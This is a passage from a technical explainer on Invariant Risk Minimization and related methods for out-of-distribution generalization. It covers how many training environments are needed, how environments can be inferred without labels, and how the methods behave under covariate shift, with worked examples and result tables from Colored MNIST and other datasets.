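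The false predictor has a risk of 0.151 in one training environment and 0.167 in the other, while the invariant predictor has a risk of 0.18 in both. A penalty on the variance of the risks (the V-REx form of Risk Extrapolation) is therefore positive for the false predictor and zero for the invariant one. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prove in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* that adding this penalty to linear IRM leaves exactly the predictors that full IRM allows, for every value of α in the two-bit model.

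They also trained networks on Colored MNIST with the error rates at which the failure occurs. IRMX adds the two penalties with fixed weights, and PAIR is Pareto IRM with both penalties.

| Method | Accuracy with color reversed |
|---|---|
| ERM | 73.3% |
| IRMv1 | 76.8% |
| V-REx | 82.9% |
| IRMX | 81.6% |
| PAIR | 83.7% |
| Ideal invariant model | 90% |

Most of the gain over IRMv1 comes from V-REx, which does nearly as well alone as in combination. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx alone resolves the two-bit failure. They keep the IRMv1 penalty because V-REx lost accuracy faster when they made the training environments more alike. Similar environments leave little difference between the risks to penalize. The accuracies are also an imperfect test of the gap, since ERM and the false predictor would both score 90% in the two-bit model. Part of the shortfall probably comes from digits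 that the network does not recognize well, where even a modest weight on color can determine the prediction.

The fix also assumes that the invariant predictor has the same risk in every environment. This is false in the example with two numerical inputs, where the invariant predictor, "predict X₁", would incur a variance penalty.

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* reverses IRM's condition and requires the average prediction for each label to be the same in every environment. Its practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that the average of prediction × label be equal across environments. In the two-bit model this average is a·w₁ + b·w₂, which is the same for two different values of b only if the color weight w₂ is 0. This single linear equation removes the color exactly, and the remaining problem has one minimum.

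MRI-v1 relies on the label having the same distribution in every environment. In the example with two numerical inputs, the variance of the label is 20 in one environment and 40 in the other. For the predictor aX₁ + bX₂, where a and b are now the two weights, the average of prediction × label is s(a + 2b). This average is the same in both environments only if a + 2b = 0, and every such predictor is uncorrelated with the label. MRI-v1 would therefore return "always predict 0" on a problem that IRM solves.

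*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* proposes extrapolating the IRMv1 penalty to unseen environments. This does not rule out the non-invariant predictor, because its penalty is zero in every two-bit environment with the same α, and the extrapolated penalty is therefore also zero.

The stronger penalties close the gap in the two-bit model, but each needs further assumptions or has no guarantee for deep networks. The theory behind CLOvE, for example, covers only linear models with unlimited data. In November 2026, Grunenwald and colleagues still described IRMv1 as the form of IRM people typically use.

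## Which environments are needed, and how many

A predictor can pass even an exact test of invariance in the training environments and still fail in other environments. In the two-input example, a regression that relies on the spurious feature X₂ passes the test if the training environments differ only in the variance of X₁. So the way the environments differ matters, as well as their number.

Arjovsky and colleagues point out two ways to end up with useless environments. Two random subsets of one dataset have the same distribution, so they have no differences to compare. Splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable produces different distributions but can also create new spurious correlations and destroy the invariant relationship.

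### The original guarantee for linear models

Theorem 9 of the IRM paper gives a sufficient number of environments for a linear problem. It assumes that the label is a weighted sum of hidden invariant features, plus zero-mean noise independent of those features. The inputs are a linear mixture of the invariant features and spurious ones, and a linear transformation must be able to recover the invariant features from them. The noise may be correlated with the spurious features, as it is with X₂. The theorem requires neither Gaussian data nor a causal graph.

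Let d be the number of inputs and r the rank of Φ, which is the number of independent features that Φ keeps. Suppose there are more than

d − r + d/r

training environments, and that they lie in "linear general position". Then a predictor built on Φ that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across every other environment that fits the model.

Linear general position means that the environments differ enough to rule out every wrong predictor. At any vector of d weights other than the correct one, the gradients of the training environments' risks must span more than d − r dimensions.

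The proof starts from the fact that a representation of rank r discards d − r dimensions. If the classifier is optimal in an environment, the gradient of the risk there must lie within the discarded dimensions, because otherwise a different classifier would lower the risk. Gradients that span more than d − r dimensions can't all lie there, so only the right weights can be optimal in every environment.

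With ten inputs, a representation that keeps five features needs more than 10 − 5 + 10/5 = 7 environments, so eight are enough. A representation that keeps one feature needs 20, and one that keeps nine needs three. A representation that keeps ten features from the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit needs 853.

Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic, and two environments were often enough in their experiments. The two-input example has d = 2 and r = 1, so the theorem requires four environments, but two were enough.

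*Invariant Risk Minimization* also proves that linear general position almost always holds if the inputs' variances and correlations differ arbitrarily between environments. But real environments may differ in only a few specific ways. If only the variance of X₁ changes, the regression with weights 0.091 and 0.909 has a gradient of zero in every environment, so the gradients span no dimensions, however many environments there are.

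### As many environments as spurious features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found the exact threshold for one classification problem. The label y is +1 or −1. The invariant features are Gaussian with mean y·μ, and μ and the variance are the same in every environment. The spurious features are Gaussian with mean y·μₑ and variance σₑ², both of which depend on the environment. The input is a function of all these features that loses no information. The analysis assumes unlimited data.

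Let k be the number of spurious features. If the function and the representation are both linear, IRM finds the best invariant predictor exactly when there are more than k training environments, apart from degenerate cases. With k or fewer environments, some predictor that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor.

For example, suppose there is one invariant feature with mean 1 when y = +1, and two spurious features with the means in the table. All variances are 1, both labels are equally common, and all means change sign when y = −1.

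| Environment | Mean of first spurious feature | Mean of second spurious feature | Mean of their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Training 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Test | −3 | −1 | −4 |

For a Gaussian feature with mean ±m and variance v, the best coefficient for predicting the log-odds of the label is 2m/v. The first spurious feature's best coefficient is 6 in one training environment and 2 in the other, so its relationship with the label changes. But the sum of the two spurious features has mean ±4 and variance 2 in both environments, so its best coefficient is 4 in both.

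A representation that outputs the invariant feature and this sum therefore satisfies the IRM constraint. Its predictor is right 99.9% of the time in training, compared with 84% for the invariant feature alone. In the test environment, where the correlations have reversed, the predictor is right 1% of the time.

A third training environment in which both spurious features have mean 1 would solve the problem, because the best coefficient on their sum would then be 2, and no other combination works in all three environments. A third environment with both means equal to 2 would not help, because it lies halfway between the first two and the sum still has mean 4.

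The general construction looks for weights p on the spurious features such that

p · μₑ = c · σₑ² in every training environment e,

for some constant c other than zero. The mean of the weighted combination is then proportional to its variance, so its best coefficient is the same everywhere. This is one equation per environment with k unknown weights. It has a solution whenever there are at most k environments and their means are linearly independent.

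Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a predictor can satisfy the constraint using only spurious features and still make fewer training errors than the best invariant predictor. In the example, the sum alone predicts correctly 99.8% of the time. So a predictor that solves the IRM problem need not be even approximately invariant.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* proves a lower threshold than Theorem 9. With three invariant and six spurious features, it requires seven environments instead of ten. The paper still predicts that most real problems will have too few environments, because images are likely to have far more spurious features than there are environments available.

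They tested the threshold by training IRM on data with these same dimensions. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy, and the spurious ones allowed almost perfect accuracy until their correlation with the label reversed. With fewer than six training environments, IRM did about as badly as ERM after the reversal. A few runs succeeded with six, and with seven or more, IRM came close to the best invariant predictor. In this linear problem, training found the bad solutions that the theory predicts. It was also unstable, and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the penalty weight and learning rate were carefully tuned.

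### A predictor that only looks invariant

When the representation can be nonlinear, counting environments is no longer enough. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to extend their theorem to this case but could not find a suitable version of its general position assumption. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that shows why extending the theorem is hard.

The construction draws a ball around the spurious features' mean in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of that environment's examples. The representation outputs only the invariant features inside the balls and all features outside them, where the classifier uses the spurious features as ERM would.

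In high dimensions, very few training examples fall outside the balls. Suppose there are 100 spurious features, each with variance 1. An example then lies about 10 units from its environment's mean, and the theorem's bound implies that at most about four in a million lie more than 14 units away. A training set of 50,000 images would probably contain none that far out. If p is the share of examples outside the balls, the invariance penalty is at most proportional to p², while using the spurious features on those examples reduces risk in proportion to p. The flawed predictor can therefore have a lower IRMv1 objective than the invariant one.

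In a new environment whose mean is 20 units from every training mean, examples lie about 22 units from those means, so nearly all of them fall outside the balls and the predictor classifies them as an ERM predictor would. If the correlations have also reversed strongly enough, the predictor's error rate can exceed 97%.

The theorem proves that this predictor exists and that the objective barely penalizes it, but not that training finds it. To find it, a network would have to learn to switch behavior at the edge of the balls, where it has almost no data. However, nothing in the objective makes the network ignore spurious features outside the balls, so any guarantee that it ignores them would have to come from how networks extrapolate.

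Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in the nonlinear case, and that ERM would work just as well if the training environments covered the range of possible environments. This conclusion is broader than their theorem. Kamath and colleagues note that the theorem's construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so the representation can memorize where each one lies. In Colored MNIST, every digit occurs in both colors during training, so there is no empty region where a predictor could switch its behavior. IRM does far better than ERM there, even though the training environments don't cover the test environment.

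### When two environments are enough

In the two-bit model of Colored MNIST, a predictor that is invariant across two different environments with the same label noise is invariant across every environment with that label noise. Kamath and colleagues prove this for full IRM and for linear IRM.

Kamath and colleagues then ask when a few environments are enough in general. Suppose a parameter θ determines the environment, as the reliability of the color does in the two-bit model. Even if the distribution changes continuously with θ, a few environments may not be enough. They construct a continuous family, with θ between 0 and 1, in which even training on every environment with θ below ¼ does not reveal which predictors are invariant over the whole range, because the distribution can start to change in a new way after ¼.

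Almost any two environments are enough for full IRM if there are finitely many possible inputs and labels and the probabilities are analytic functions of θ, meaning that a power series describes them near every point. Analyticity helps because the behavior of such a function on a small interval determines it everywhere.

A representation can only sort the finitely many inputs into groups, so there are finitely many groupings to check. If a grouping is not invariant over the whole family, the difference in average label between two environments is an analytic function of their two parameters that is not zero everywhere. Such a function is zero only on a negligible set of pairs, so a pair chosen at random will expose every bad grouping at once.

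This argument doesn't carry over to linear IRM, where there are infinitely many predictors to rule out. The proof for that case requires a continuous range of training environments. Both results assume the probabilities are known exactly. Two very similar environments may differ enough in theory but too little to detect in a finite sample.

Other methods need fewer environments than IRM because they use more of the data's structure. In the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the covariance of the inputs within one class has a part that is the same in every environment and a spurious part proportional to σₑ². Subtracting one environment's covariance from another's cancels the shared part and leaves the spurious directions. A classifier trained only on the other directions is invariant, so two environments are enough for any number of spurious features.

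*Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) gives this subtraction in an appendix. The number of environments its main method needs grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features. In *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) propose ISR-Cov, which uses covariances, and ISR-Mean, which uses class averages. ISR-Mean needs k + 1 environments, because each environment after the first reveals only one new direction in which the averages move. A later version, *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023), proves that having more classes reduces the number of environments needed. ISR-Cov and ISR-Mean also improved the worst-case accuracy of already trained models on three real image and text datasets.

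These gains depend on stronger assumptions than IRM makes. The subtraction gives no information if the variances are equal, as in the example above with two spurious features. It also requires the invariant features to have the same distribution within each class in every environment. In the example with two numerical inputs, the variance given the label changes for X₁ but not for X₂, so the subtraction would mark the invariant feature, X₁, as spurious.

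### When the invariant features determine the label

In some classification tasks, more environments don't help IRM. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trace this failure to invariant features that are fully informative, meaning that the rest of the input adds no information about the label once these features are known. They argue that most datasets labeled by people are like this, since an annotator labeling a photo of a cow, for example, looks at the animal rather than the pasture. Colored MNIST is an exception because its colors depend on the labels after some have been randomly flipped, so color adds information about the label that the digit's shape lacks.

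Suppose an invariant feature x₁ is 0 or 1 and always equals the label, and a spurious feature x₂ agrees with it most of the time. A linear classifier predicts 1 when

a(x₁ − ½) + b(x₂ − ½) > 0.

The classifier makes no errors if a > |b|, however often x₂ is wrong. If the loss is the error rate, every classifier with a > |b| therefore satisfies the IRM constraint, and even infinitely many environments of this kind would not distinguish them. They differ only when x₂ takes a new value. With a = 1 and b = 0.9, an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 3 scores 1.75, so the classifier wrongly predicts 1.

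Ahuja and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on which features leave the range seen in training:

- If all combinations of features stay within that range, ERM and IRM both succeed, even with some weight on spurious features.
- If the spurious features leave it, both methods fail.
- If the invariant features can leave it and a gap separates the two classes, no algorithm has a guarantee, because many boundaries fit through the gap and the training data cannot show which is right.

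Linear regression avoids the last problem, because a line fitted over a short range also fixes the predictions outside it.

"Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization" proposes an information bottleneck to handle spurious features that leave the training range. Among the invariant predictors with low risk, the method chooses the one whose output has the lowest entropy, a measure of how much information it carries. Suppose x₁ determines the label and x₂ is a spurious feature that agrees with x₁ 90% of the time. A representation that keeps both carries 1.47 bits, and one that keeps either alone carries 1 bit. Only the 1-bit representation that keeps x₁ predicts the label without error, so the method chooses it.

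Entropy is hard to optimize directly, so the practical method, IB-IRM, adds the variance of the predictions to the IRMv1 objective. A smaller variance lowers the maximum possible entropy. IB-ERM is the variant without the invariance penalty.

The information bottleneck can't replace the invariance constraint. If the label depends on two invariant bits together, and a single spurious bit matches the label more reliably, the spurious bit has lower entropy and lower risk. In theory, IB-IRM handles fully and partially informative features, given suitable environments, while IB-ERM handles only fully informative ones.

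The experiments support the information bottleneck more clearly than its combination with IRM. On an artificial task with fully informative features and three environments, the error rate was 42% for ERM, 45% for IRM and 0% for both bottleneck methods. With six environments, it was 2% for IB-ERM but 43% for IB-IRM. IB-ERM also did better than IB-IRM on a dataset made from COCO photographs. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that better tuning would help, but a user without test data may be unable to do it.

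Here, too, the fact that bad solutions exist doesn't mean training will find them. In the example with x₁ and x₂, gradient descent on the ERM objective eventually removes the weight on x₂, but very slowly. In one calculation, by the time IB-ERM had reduced this weight to 0.1% of the weight on x₁, it was still at least 9% under ERM.

### Data without environment labels

Many datasets have no record of which environment each example came from. One response is to infer the environments from the mistakes of an ordinary model. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, introduced a method of this kind called EIIL, which has three steps:

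1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM.
2. Keep that model fixed and divide the examples into two environments so that its IRMv1 penalty is as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on these environments with IRM or another method that uses environments.

The derivative in the penalty is an average of z · (p − Y), where z is the logit and p the predicted probability. This product is negative for examples that the reference model classifies correctly and positive for its mistakes. The penalty is therefore largest when one environment contains the correctly classified examples and the other contains the mistakes.

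On Colored MNIST, the reference model relies mostly on color, so the inferred environments are close to one in which color always matches the label and one in which it never does. They differ much more than the original environments, in which color matches the label 80% and 90% of the time. Creager and colleagues report better test accuracy with the inferred environments than IRM achieves with the original ones.

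EIIL depends on its reference model relying on the spurious feature. In the original paper's tests on Colored MNIST, EIIL did better than IRM when more than 20% of the labels were noisy, but it failed when fewer than 10% were. With so little noise, shape predicts the label better than color does, so the reference model relies on shape and the resulting split into environments is no longer useful.

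A related difficulty is that a reference model trained for too long also learns the exceptions, so its mistakes stop being informative. Choosing when to stop usually requires some examples with environment labels, which the method was meant to avoid. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem.

XRM trains two networks, each on a random half of the data. When one network confidently misclassifies an example from the other's half, the example's label often switches to the mistaken one for the rest of training. The networks thus reinforce each other's mistakes and rely more and more on simple patterns. After training, XRM puts an example in the "mistake" environment if either network's prediction differs from the original label. It chooses its settings by counting switched labels, so it needs no environment labels.

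Pezeshki and colleagues tested XRM's environments with GroupDRO, which minimizes the risk in the worst group of examples. Across seven datasets, accuracy in the worst group averaged 78.1% with XRM's environments and 70.1% with human labels. The advantage comes from Colored MNIST, where the scores were 69.7% and 10.1%. On the other six datasets, XRM roughly matched human labels, averaging 79.5% against 80.1%. The main experiments did not include IRM, so they are only indirect evidence that XRM's environments would suit it.

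Both methods assume that the easiest pattern to learn is the spurious one. Lopez-Paz, a coauthor of IRM and XRM, still defended a similar hypothesis in November 2026. But Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that no method can verify this assumption from inputs and labels alone. Their proof uses two datasets that look identical once pooled.

In Colored MNIST, shape matches the label 75% of the time in both training environments, and color matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In the alternative dataset, MCOLOR, color matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, and shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. After pooling the environments, shape matches the label 75% of the time and color 85%, and each combination of shape, color and label has the same frequency in both datasets. Yet the invariant feature is shape in Colored MNIST and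 color in MCOLOR. The table gives each method's accuracy in a test environment where the spurious feature is usually wrong.

| Method | Uses environment labels | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the invariant feature only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL treats color as spurious both times, because color is the stronger predictor in the pooled data. XRM has the same limit. Lin and colleagues prove that, for any pooled distribution, another process with different invariant features could have produced the same data.

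Some additional information is therefore necessary, but it doesn't have to be a ready-made environment label. The ZIN method uses a variable Z recorded with each example, such as time or place. It learns to divide the examples by Z so that classifiers fitted to each part outperform the shared classifier by as much as possible, and it trains the representation to keep this advantage small. Lin and colleagues prove that two conditions are necessary for the method to work, and sufficient under some further assumptions. Z must add no information about the label once the invariant features are known, and for every spurious feature, some division by Z must change that feature's relationship with the label.

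Letting ZIN split the data into environments can work better than splitting by hand. In one test, it predicted house prices, with the year of construction as Z. Trained on houses built up to 1950, it had a mean squared error of 0.33 on newer houses, compared with 0.48 for ERM and 0.45 for IRM with one environment per decade.

A variable that directly helps predict the label is a poor choice for Z. Lin and colleagues also trained models to identify land cover from satellite data outside Africa and tested them in Africa. ZIN was 66.1% accurate with location as Z but 62.5% accurate with climate, which itself affects what grows in a place. ERM reached 58.3%, and EIIL, which uses no extra variable, reached 64.8%.

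## What happens under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, only how often each input occurs changes between environments, and IRM does not directly address such changes. The claim that IRM fails under covariate shift can mean that it adds nothing to ERM, that it harms a model with limited flexibility, that it has nothing to compare when environments share no inputs, or that it needs more data. Each of these is true under different conditions.

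### Why a flexible model gains nothing

Under pure covariate shift, the best predictor in every environment is m(x), the average label for input x. The raw input therefore already satisfies the IRM constraint, and Φ does not need to remove anything. With enough data, ERM also learns m(x), because a predictor that is best for each input is also best for any mixture of inputs.

Arjovsky and colleagues largely concede this in their closing dialogue. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), who introduced REx in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, also expect no gain over ERM from methods that only promote invariance. Their further claim that every predictor is invariant in this setting is too strong, because a network that keeps only a photograph's dominant color can still fail the invariance constraint. But ERM does not need the constraint, since nothing in ERM limits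 a flexible network with enough data to the dominant color.

### ERM and IRM with limited data

How much data is "enough" could still differ between the two methods. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, calculate how many training examples guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, a risk within ν of the lowest possible. In their set-up, training chooses among H candidate predictors. No loss exceeds L, and no derivative in the invariance penalty exceeds L′. IRM accepts a candidate if its estimated penalty is at most ε. Under covariate shift, these numbers of examples suffice:

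- ERM: (8L²/ν²) · log(2H/δ)
- IRM: the larger of (8L²/ν²) · log(4H/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²) · log(2/δ)

With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the first IRM expression is only 4% larger than the ERM expression. The second IRM expression ensures that an unlucky sample does not make IRM reject the correct predictor. It does not grow with H, because this guarantee is needed for only that one candidate.

Ahuja and colleagues conclude that the two methods need similar amounts of data when H is large, but this depends on how strict the penalty is. If L and L′ are both 1 and ε is a tenth of ν, the second expression is about 42 times the ERM number. Both bounds give a sufficient number of examples, and fewer may be enough, so comparing the bounds doesn't show which method needs less data. The result also assumes that m is among the candidates and that every environment covers all possible inputs.

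When a spurious feature is instead an effect of the label, or shares a hidden cause with it, ERM converges to the wrong predictor however much data it gets. For linear and polynomial models with suitable environments, (16L′⁴/ε²) · log(2H/δ) examples bring IRM's weights within √ε of the correct ones. Halving that distance takes 16 times as many examples. The theorem behind this bound excludes candidates close to the zero predictor, which would otherwise satisfy IRM's constraint. For polynomials of degree p in n inputs, the number of environments must also grow in proportion to nᵖ.

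Ahuja and colleagues tested these predictions on four versions of Colored MNIST. In each version the color is a misleading cue, but the cue arises in a different way:

- **Covariate shift.** The labels have no noise and each digit gets a random color. The researchers then keep images selectively, so that color matches the label in 90% and 80% of the training images and 10% of the test images.
- **Confounding.** The color depends on whether the label was one of the 25% that the researchers flipped. A model can use it to correct the label suggested by the digit, until the link reverses at test time.
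- **Anticausal.** This is the original task, in which the label determines the color.
- **Mixed.** The label determines the color in 80% of the images, and the flip determines it in the rest.

The table gives the error rate in the test environment, averaged over ten runs.

| Version | Method | 1,000 training images | 10,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | ERM | 47.3% | 15.8% | 8.2% |
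| Covariate shift | IRM | 42.8% | 14.8% | 9.6% |
| Confounding | ERM | 65.2% | 66.9% | 67.6% |
| Confounding | IRM | 65.6% | 59.3% | 44.9% |
| Anticausal | ERM | 78.0% | 74.7% | 72.0% |
| Anticausal | IRM | 77.1% | 60.4% | 32.8% |
| Mixed | ERM | 65.4% | 62.1% | 59.7% |
| Mixed | IRM | 67.0% | 51.5% | 32.8% |

Under covariate shift, both methods learn to ignore the color as the data grow, and neither consistently has the lower error. The high error with 1,000 images shows that covariate shift can seriously hurt accuracy when data are scarce, and IRM does little to prevent this. In the other three versions, more data barely help ERM but help IRM a lot. With 5,000 images, IRM was still at most two points better than ERM on any of these three. Even with 60,000, its error under confounding was close to that of random guessing, while a classifier that read every digit correctly would have an error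 of 25%.

ERM did slightly better than IRM overall in linear regression under covariate shift. IRM's weights were somewhat closer to the true ones with 50 or 200 examples, but with 2,000 examples their squared error was about twice that of ERM's (0.035 against 0.018).

### How a limited model can lose

Both arguments above rely on the model being flexible enough to represent m. If it is not, IRM can do harm even when there is no spurious feature.

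Suppose that Y = X² everywhere. The inputs are 1 and 2 in one environment and 2 and 3 in the other, all equally common. The model can only predict aX, a straight line through the origin. The best slope is the average of XY divided by the average of X²:

- inputs 1 and 2: (1 + 8)/(1 + 4) = 1.8
- inputs 2 and 3: (8 + 27)/(4 + 9) ≈ 2.69
- pooled data: (9 + 35)/(5 + 13) ≈ 2.44

In each environment, the derivative Gₑ is zero only at that environment's best slope and at a = 0, so only the zero predictor satisfies the constraint in both. Its summed risk is 28.5, compared with 1.6 for the pooled line. The best slopes differ because the best straight-line fit to a curve depends on where the inputs lie, but the constraint has the same effect as if a spurious feature had caused the difference. Giving the model X² as a second input would fix this, since a coefficient of 1 on X² is exactly right in both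 environments.

IRMv1 is a little less strict. Its objective is lowest near a slope of zero once λ exceeds about 0.93, but a local minimum remains at a slope of about 2.54 however large λ becomes. Gradient descent starting from the ERM solution, as it roughly does after a warm-up, would end at that local minimum and perform almost as well as ERM.

The IRM paper has a similar example, in which Y = X² and the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centered on zero. There too, the only linear invariant predictor is zero. But ERM does no better, because the best line through the origin is flat when the inputs are symmetric around zero. In the paper's closing dialogue, Arjovsky and colleagues have a character named Eric conclude that invariance works best with flexible models. For a limited model, Eric would use cross-validation to lower the penalty weight and return to "good old ERM".

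### Protecting rare inputs

REx does much better on the example with two pairs of inputs. It pushes the environments' risks to be equal, and they are equal at a slope of 2.5, where each is 0.81. The summed risk is then only about 1% above the minimum.

Krueger and colleagues argue that equalizing risks across environments gives REx an advantage over IRM whenever a model's capacity is limited. ERM uses that capacity to fit common inputs, because they contribute most to the average loss, and the inputs it fits poorly may become common in a new environment. If the training environments contain different shares of a poorly fitted type of input, their risks differ, and equalizing the risks forces the model to improve on that type.

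Their illustration uses two types of input, "costly" and "cheap", that the model cannot distinguish, so training can only set how often it predicts "costly". Suppose that missing a costly input has a loss of 4, that a false alarm has a loss of 1, and that costly inputs make up 5% of one training environment and 15% of the other. ERM produces a model that always predicts "cheap", with risks of 0.2 and 0.6. Minimizing the larger of the two risks produces the same model. In a new environment with 90% costly inputs, this model has a risk of 3.6. The two training risks are equal only if the model predicts "costly" 80% of the time, and its risk is then 0.8 for every mix of inputs.

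This protection doubles the average training risk, from 0.4 to 0.8. It also rests on the assumption that an environment has a high risk because training gave it too little weight. If an environment has a high risk because its labels are noisy, equalizing the risks can make the predictions worse.

Even a model with ample capacity may neglect rare inputs. Krueger and colleagues point to Waterbirds, an image dataset in which some combinations of bird and background are rare. Minimizing the worst group's risk considerably improved accuracy on these rare groups, even though the network already classified every training image correctly.

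### Environments with no inputs in common

The IRM constraint compares environments only at feature values that occur in both. In a sequel to the IRM paper's dialogue, Ahuja and colleagues describe one environment with photographs of birds and another with sketches. If even the ideal representation places photographs and sketches in different regions, IRM has no advantage over ERM.

Arjovsky and colleagues discuss two ways around this. One is to transform the inputs so that the features of all environments overlap, which brings back the problems of methods that match feature distributions. They chose the other, which is to assume that the classifier is simple. A straight line fitted in one region also makes predictions in every other region, so environments can be compared even when they share no inputs.

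The simple form has to be the right one, however, or the constraint may reject the correct relationship. Take Y = X² again, with inputs 1 and 2 in one environment and 4 and 5 in the other. An unrestricted classifier can follow different rules on the two pairs, so the constraint excludes nothing that depends on X, whether useful or harmful. If the classifier must be a line through the origin, its best slope is 1.8 on the first pair and 4.61 on the second, so the constraint excludes everything except zero.

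Ahuja and colleagues suggest a rough diagnostic. If the features of two environments overlap strongly but ERM models trained separately on each environment disagree a lot, the models are probably using spurious features and IRM may help. This is a conjecture that they did not test.

### Colored MNIST with covariate shift added

Pure covariate shift leaves IRM with little to do, but real environments may combine it with changes in a spurious feature. Krueger and colleagues built this combination into Colored MNIST. Color remains a misleading cue whose reliability differs between the training environments, and a number p controls an additional imbalance:

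- **Class imbalance:** p is the share of digits from 0 to 4, so the mix of labels changes as well.
- **Digit imbalance:** p is the share of the digits 1, 2, 6 and 7. The researchers remove 0 and 5, which leaves two digits of each class on either side of the split.
- **Color imbalance:** red and green each come in two versions, and p is the share of the first version.

At p = 0, the training environments share no digits, or no versions of a color. They become more alike as p rises.

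With the settings from the original IRM experiment, V-REx did significantly better than IRM in all three variants. On the original task the two methods had been close, with V-REx at 68.7% and IRM at 66.9%. To check whether poor settings explained IRM's results, Krueger and colleagues tried 340 random combinations of settings for each value of p and counted how many beat random guessing in the test environment.

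| Variant | p | IRM | REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | 0.1 | 0% | 4.4% |
| Digit imbalance | 0.1 | 0% | 23.7% |
| Color imbalance | 0.2 | 0% | 2.0% |

Bad tuning is unlikely to explain why IRM failed completely across so many settings. For the digit variants, a more likely explanation is lack of overlap, since few images of any given digit appear in one of the two environments. But REx only had to exceed 50% accuracy to pass the test, which is a low bar. In the color variant, it did so with about 7 of the 340 combinations, and a user without test data would have trouble finding those. At the high end of the range of p, IRM succeeded with a larger share of settings than REx, which more often learned to use color in reverse.

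Krueger and colleagues also trained simulated robots with reinforcement learning, where the inputs change with the robot's behavior. The robot received noisy measurements of its own state, plus a clean copy of one or two of them. They multiplied the copy by 1 or 2 in the training environments and by 3 in the test environment, so relying on it was risky. They tuned each method on one task and tested it on two others, where REx did better than both IRM and ERM. This suggests that REx's advantage extends beyond digits, but they did not vary covariate shift separately, so other differences between the methods may have contributed.

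### When the invariant features shift

In *Weighted Risk Invariance*, Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024) study a more specific case they call invariant covariate shift. The distribution of the invariant features changes between environments, but their relationship with the label stays the same, and the spurious features remain unreliable. For example, the share of patients who smoke may differ between hospitals, although smoking affects the risk of lung cancer equally in all of them.

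The right predictor still satisfies the IRM constraint under this shift, but Wong and colleagues see a statistical difficulty. IRMv1 averages a derivative over a whole environment, so a violation that affects few examples has little influence on the average. A predictor that is miscalibrated on 10% of the examples has a tenth of the average derivative it would have if the same error affected all of them, and the penalty, which squares that average, is a hundredth as large. Random error in the average shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the violation takes roughly 100 times as much data.

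In a small simulation with a large shift, IRM kept selecting a spurious classifier even as the sample grew. In another, the researchers moved the means of the invariant feature apart and examined classifiers that were slightly spurious but had nearly the lowest training loss. The smallest IRM penalty among these classifiers changed considerably with the distance between the means. It should ideally have stayed clearly above zero at every distance, because none of the classifiers was invariant.

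A larger simulation by Wong and colleagues gives little support to the claim that IRM needs more data under invariant covariate shift, and they do not prove how much more it needs. The simulation had ten invariant and ten spurious features, five classes and four training environments. IRM's accuracy was 52.4% with no difference between the means of the invariant features, 49.2% with a moderate difference and 54.3% with the largest. These changes are about the size of the random variation between runs, so the shift may raise IRM's data needs in some problems and hardly matter in others.

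### Weighted risk invariance

Covariate shift causes a more basic problem for REx. If some inputs are harder than others and their frequency changes, even the right predictor has different risks in different environments. For example, if its average loss is 0.6 for smokers and 0.2 for nonsmokers, its risk is 0.28 in a hospital with 20% smokers and 0.44 in one with 60%. REx would penalize this difference even though the predictor is invariant.

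Wong and colleagues propose weighted risk invariance (WRI) to correct for this. It multiplies the loss on each example by the density of that example's invariant features in the *other* environment. For environments i and j, the weighted risk is

Rᵢⱼ(f) = average over environment i of pⱼ(x_inv) · loss,

where pⱼ(x_inv) says how common those invariant features are in environment j. The training objective is the ordinary summed risk plus λ times the sum of (Rᵢⱼ − Rⱼᵢ)² over all pairs of environments.

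For the first hospital, the weighted risk is 0.2 · 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.8 · 0.4 · 0.2 = 0.136. The second hospital's calculation has the same factors in a different order, so its weighted risk is also 0.136 and the penalty is zero. The penalty is zero for any predictor that uses only invariant features, because its expected loss at each feature value is the same in both environments. This is generally not true of a predictor that uses a spurious feature. For linear regression, Wong and colleagues prove that WRI removes all weight on spurious features if there are more environments than spurious features and the environments are varied enough.

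A more common approach to covariate shift weights examples by a ratio of densities, such as pⱼ/pᵢ. This ratio becomes very large for inputs that are rare in environment i, so a few examples can dominate the estimate. The weights in WRI avoid this problem. They are zero where the environments do not overlap, so only the ordinary training loss has any effect there.

The method needs the density of the invariant features, but finding those features is the purpose of training. In practice, the program alternates between updating the predictor with each environment's density model fixed and updating the density models with the predictor fixed. An extra term discourages very low densities, because weights of zero would let any predictor pass the invariance test. Wong and colleagues have no proof that this procedure converges to the right features.

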